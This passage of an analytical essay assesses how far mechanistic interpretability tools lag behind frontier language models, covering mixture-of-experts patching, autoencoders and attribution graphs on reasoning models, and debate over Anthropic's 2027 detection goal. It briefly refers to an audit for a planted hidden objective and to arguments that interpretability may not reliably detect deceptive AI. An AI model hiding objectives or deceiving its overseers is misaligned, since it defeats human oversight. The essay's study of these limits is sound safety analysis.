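The second collection trailed the leading models by nearly the same amount of time as the first, but its capability gap was much larger. The leading models were improving faster by then, so each month of delay meant a larger gap in points. The second collection was clearly better in the number of layers it covered.

### Mixture-of-experts, reasoning and hybrid-attention models

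A studied model can be out of date in its design as well as its capability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observed that the vast majority of mechanistic research had dealt with convolutional image models, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. It described how far the findings apply to other kinds of model as an open question.

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects a few small MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains why this makes activation patching harder to interpret. If a researcher patches one layer, the routers in later layers may select different experts. The output then changes partly because of the patched value and partly because different weights process the token.

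In a hypothetical case, patching a component lowers the logit of the right answer by 3, but by only 1 when the later routers are forced to keep their original choices. Rerouting accounts for the other 2. Both measurements are correct, but the first includes the effect of rerouting and the second excludes it. A circuit diagram based on the first would overstate the patched component's contribution.

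The number of possible routes is also a problem for automated searches. A layer may have between 8 and 256 experts, or more. There are about 400 trillion ways to pick 8 experts out of 256, and the router picks again at every layer.

Interpretability tools transferred differently to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 but kept the weights private, so outside researchers had to wait for DeepSeek-R1 before they could apply these tools.

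| Date | Model studied | Tool | Time since DeepSeek-R1's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Sparse autoencoders | About a month or less |
| March 2025 | Reasoning models of the R1 type | Sparse autoencoders | About 2 months |
| February 2026 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attribution graphs | About 13 months |

The earliest autoencoders in this table came from a team at Fudan University (Neuronpedia, *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*, 2025). A month later, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues used autoencoders to look for features specific to reasoning (*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, 2025).

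The "distill" models are small, ordinary transformers that DeepSeek trained on R1's written answers. They reason at length but lack R1's mixture-of-experts design, so these quick results address long reasoning but not that design. The company Goodfire later trained autoencoders on the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls them the first public autoencoders for a "true reasoning model" and for any model of that size. Goodfire also found that it needed new techniques to steer R1.

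Attribution graphs took about a year longer to reach reasoning models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after it learned to reason. Its adapters are sparse networks that approximate only the difference between the two versions' MLP computations, so their features describe what changed. The graphs traced hesitation in the model's output, such as stopping to reconsider, to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened the answers, often without reducing accuracy. This result is more useful than those from most single-prompt graphs because shorter answers cost less to generate.

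*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* still concerns a small model. For a large one, even the first step, collecting activations, takes a lot of storage and computing. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model released in November 2025, also uses mixture-of-experts layers. Goodfire collected activations from a single layer of it on 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression, according to its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*. Collecting them would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, but less than two days at 20,000 tokens per second, a speed that requires the software companies use to serve models to customers. A cross-layer transcoder needs activations from every layer, which would take up about 2,000 terabytes for a model with 60 layers.

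Ready-made tools shorten the delay before researchers can study a finding in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied planning in the open Qwen3 models using transcoders, each with 163,840 features, that Hanna and colleagues had released in 2025. Attribution graphs had first shown planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku roughly a year earlier.

Hybrid-attention models are the least documented case. They use ordinary attention in some layers and a mechanism that needs less compute in others, often one that updates a fixed-size state with each token, like older recurrent networks. Layers with this kind of state have no attention map to inspect. To find out why a model repeated a name from earlier in the text, a researcher has to trace how the state stored the name and whether later tokens overwrote it.

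The closest evidence for hybrid models comes from Mamba and RWKV, two designs that replace standard attention entirely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work from 2024 and 2025 that adapted steering, knowledge editing and tests of circuits to them, with varying success. These results are encouraging for hybrids, but a hybrid can also pass information back and forth between its attention layers and its other layers, which neither Mamba nor RWKV does.

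Researchers applied tools that only read or add to activations, such as autoencoders and steering, to new models within weeks or months of the weights becoming public. They took about a year to apply tools that follow a computation from layer to layer, and did so mostly on the smallest models of each new type.

### Amodei's race and the 2027 aim

Amodei's essay says he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he compares to an MRI scan. Anthropic has a more modest goal with an earlier date, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

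Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capability, because AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thinks a lead of one or two years over China, protected by export controls on chips, could give interpretability researchers the time they need. Judging by the Haiku row, a pause of about 13 months at the frontier would have closed the capability gap shown there, but it would not by itself have raised the share of prompts that the graphs explain, which is the harder problem.

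The table can't show whether Anthropic is on course to meet its 2027 goal, because none of the coverage figures is a detection rate. The closest is from the March 2025 audit, which tested for a single planted objective in one model. Later assessments report the problems Anthropic found, but there is no way to count the ones it missed, so Anthropic could meet its goal without anyone knowing.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, disputes the common argument, which its author once believed, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The post first set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, then acknowledged that Amodei had not claimed this. The record since 2025 supports the reply more than the 2027 aim, since developers still rely mainly on behavioural tests and use internal evidence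 to interpret them.

### Is understanding falling behind?

Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding is falling behind, and several other sources agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and argues that the gap is widening because capabilities grow faster than the tools can scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares Amodei's estimate that interpretability will take 5–10 years to mature with forecasts of human-level AI by 2027.

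Half of this claim is well supported, since the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The other half, that understanding grew more slowly, can't be checked directly because there is no index of understanding. The *Gemma Scope* figures support the claim if the lag is measured in points, but hardly support it if the lag is measured in months. The calendar lags in the main table don't support it at all.

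The warning is most convincing about what remains unexplained. A new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, and each of these abilities is unexplained at first. If researchers hypothetically explained 100 behaviours a year while models acquired 1,000, the unexplained total would grow by 900 a year even if the research never slowed and always used the newest model, and none of the lags would measure that growth.

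AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the gap may never close. Researchers want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and the article argues that such a description may not exist for a terabyte of weights. If so, coverage has a ceiling well below 100%, regardless of how far methods lag behind deployed models. This is a serious objection to complete explanations, but it matters less for a monitor that only has to recognise one kind of misuse.

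### The case that the gap is closing

Optimists can point to a rapid increase in research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024, and suggests the number could reach 300–500 a year by 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that every frontier laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* says researchers have already found circuits and meaningful structure in many kinds of model, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

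Inputs such as the number of papers and the size of teams can grow quickly while coverage stays low. The best evidence in the table that the gap is closing is the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, which had no calendar lag and a capability gap of only 3.6 points. It shows that a developer can now apply these tools to a nearly leading model in time for its release. To show that understanding is catching up, the developer would also need to show that the tools find a larger share of known faults in each new model than in the previous one. No developer in the table has published such a figure.
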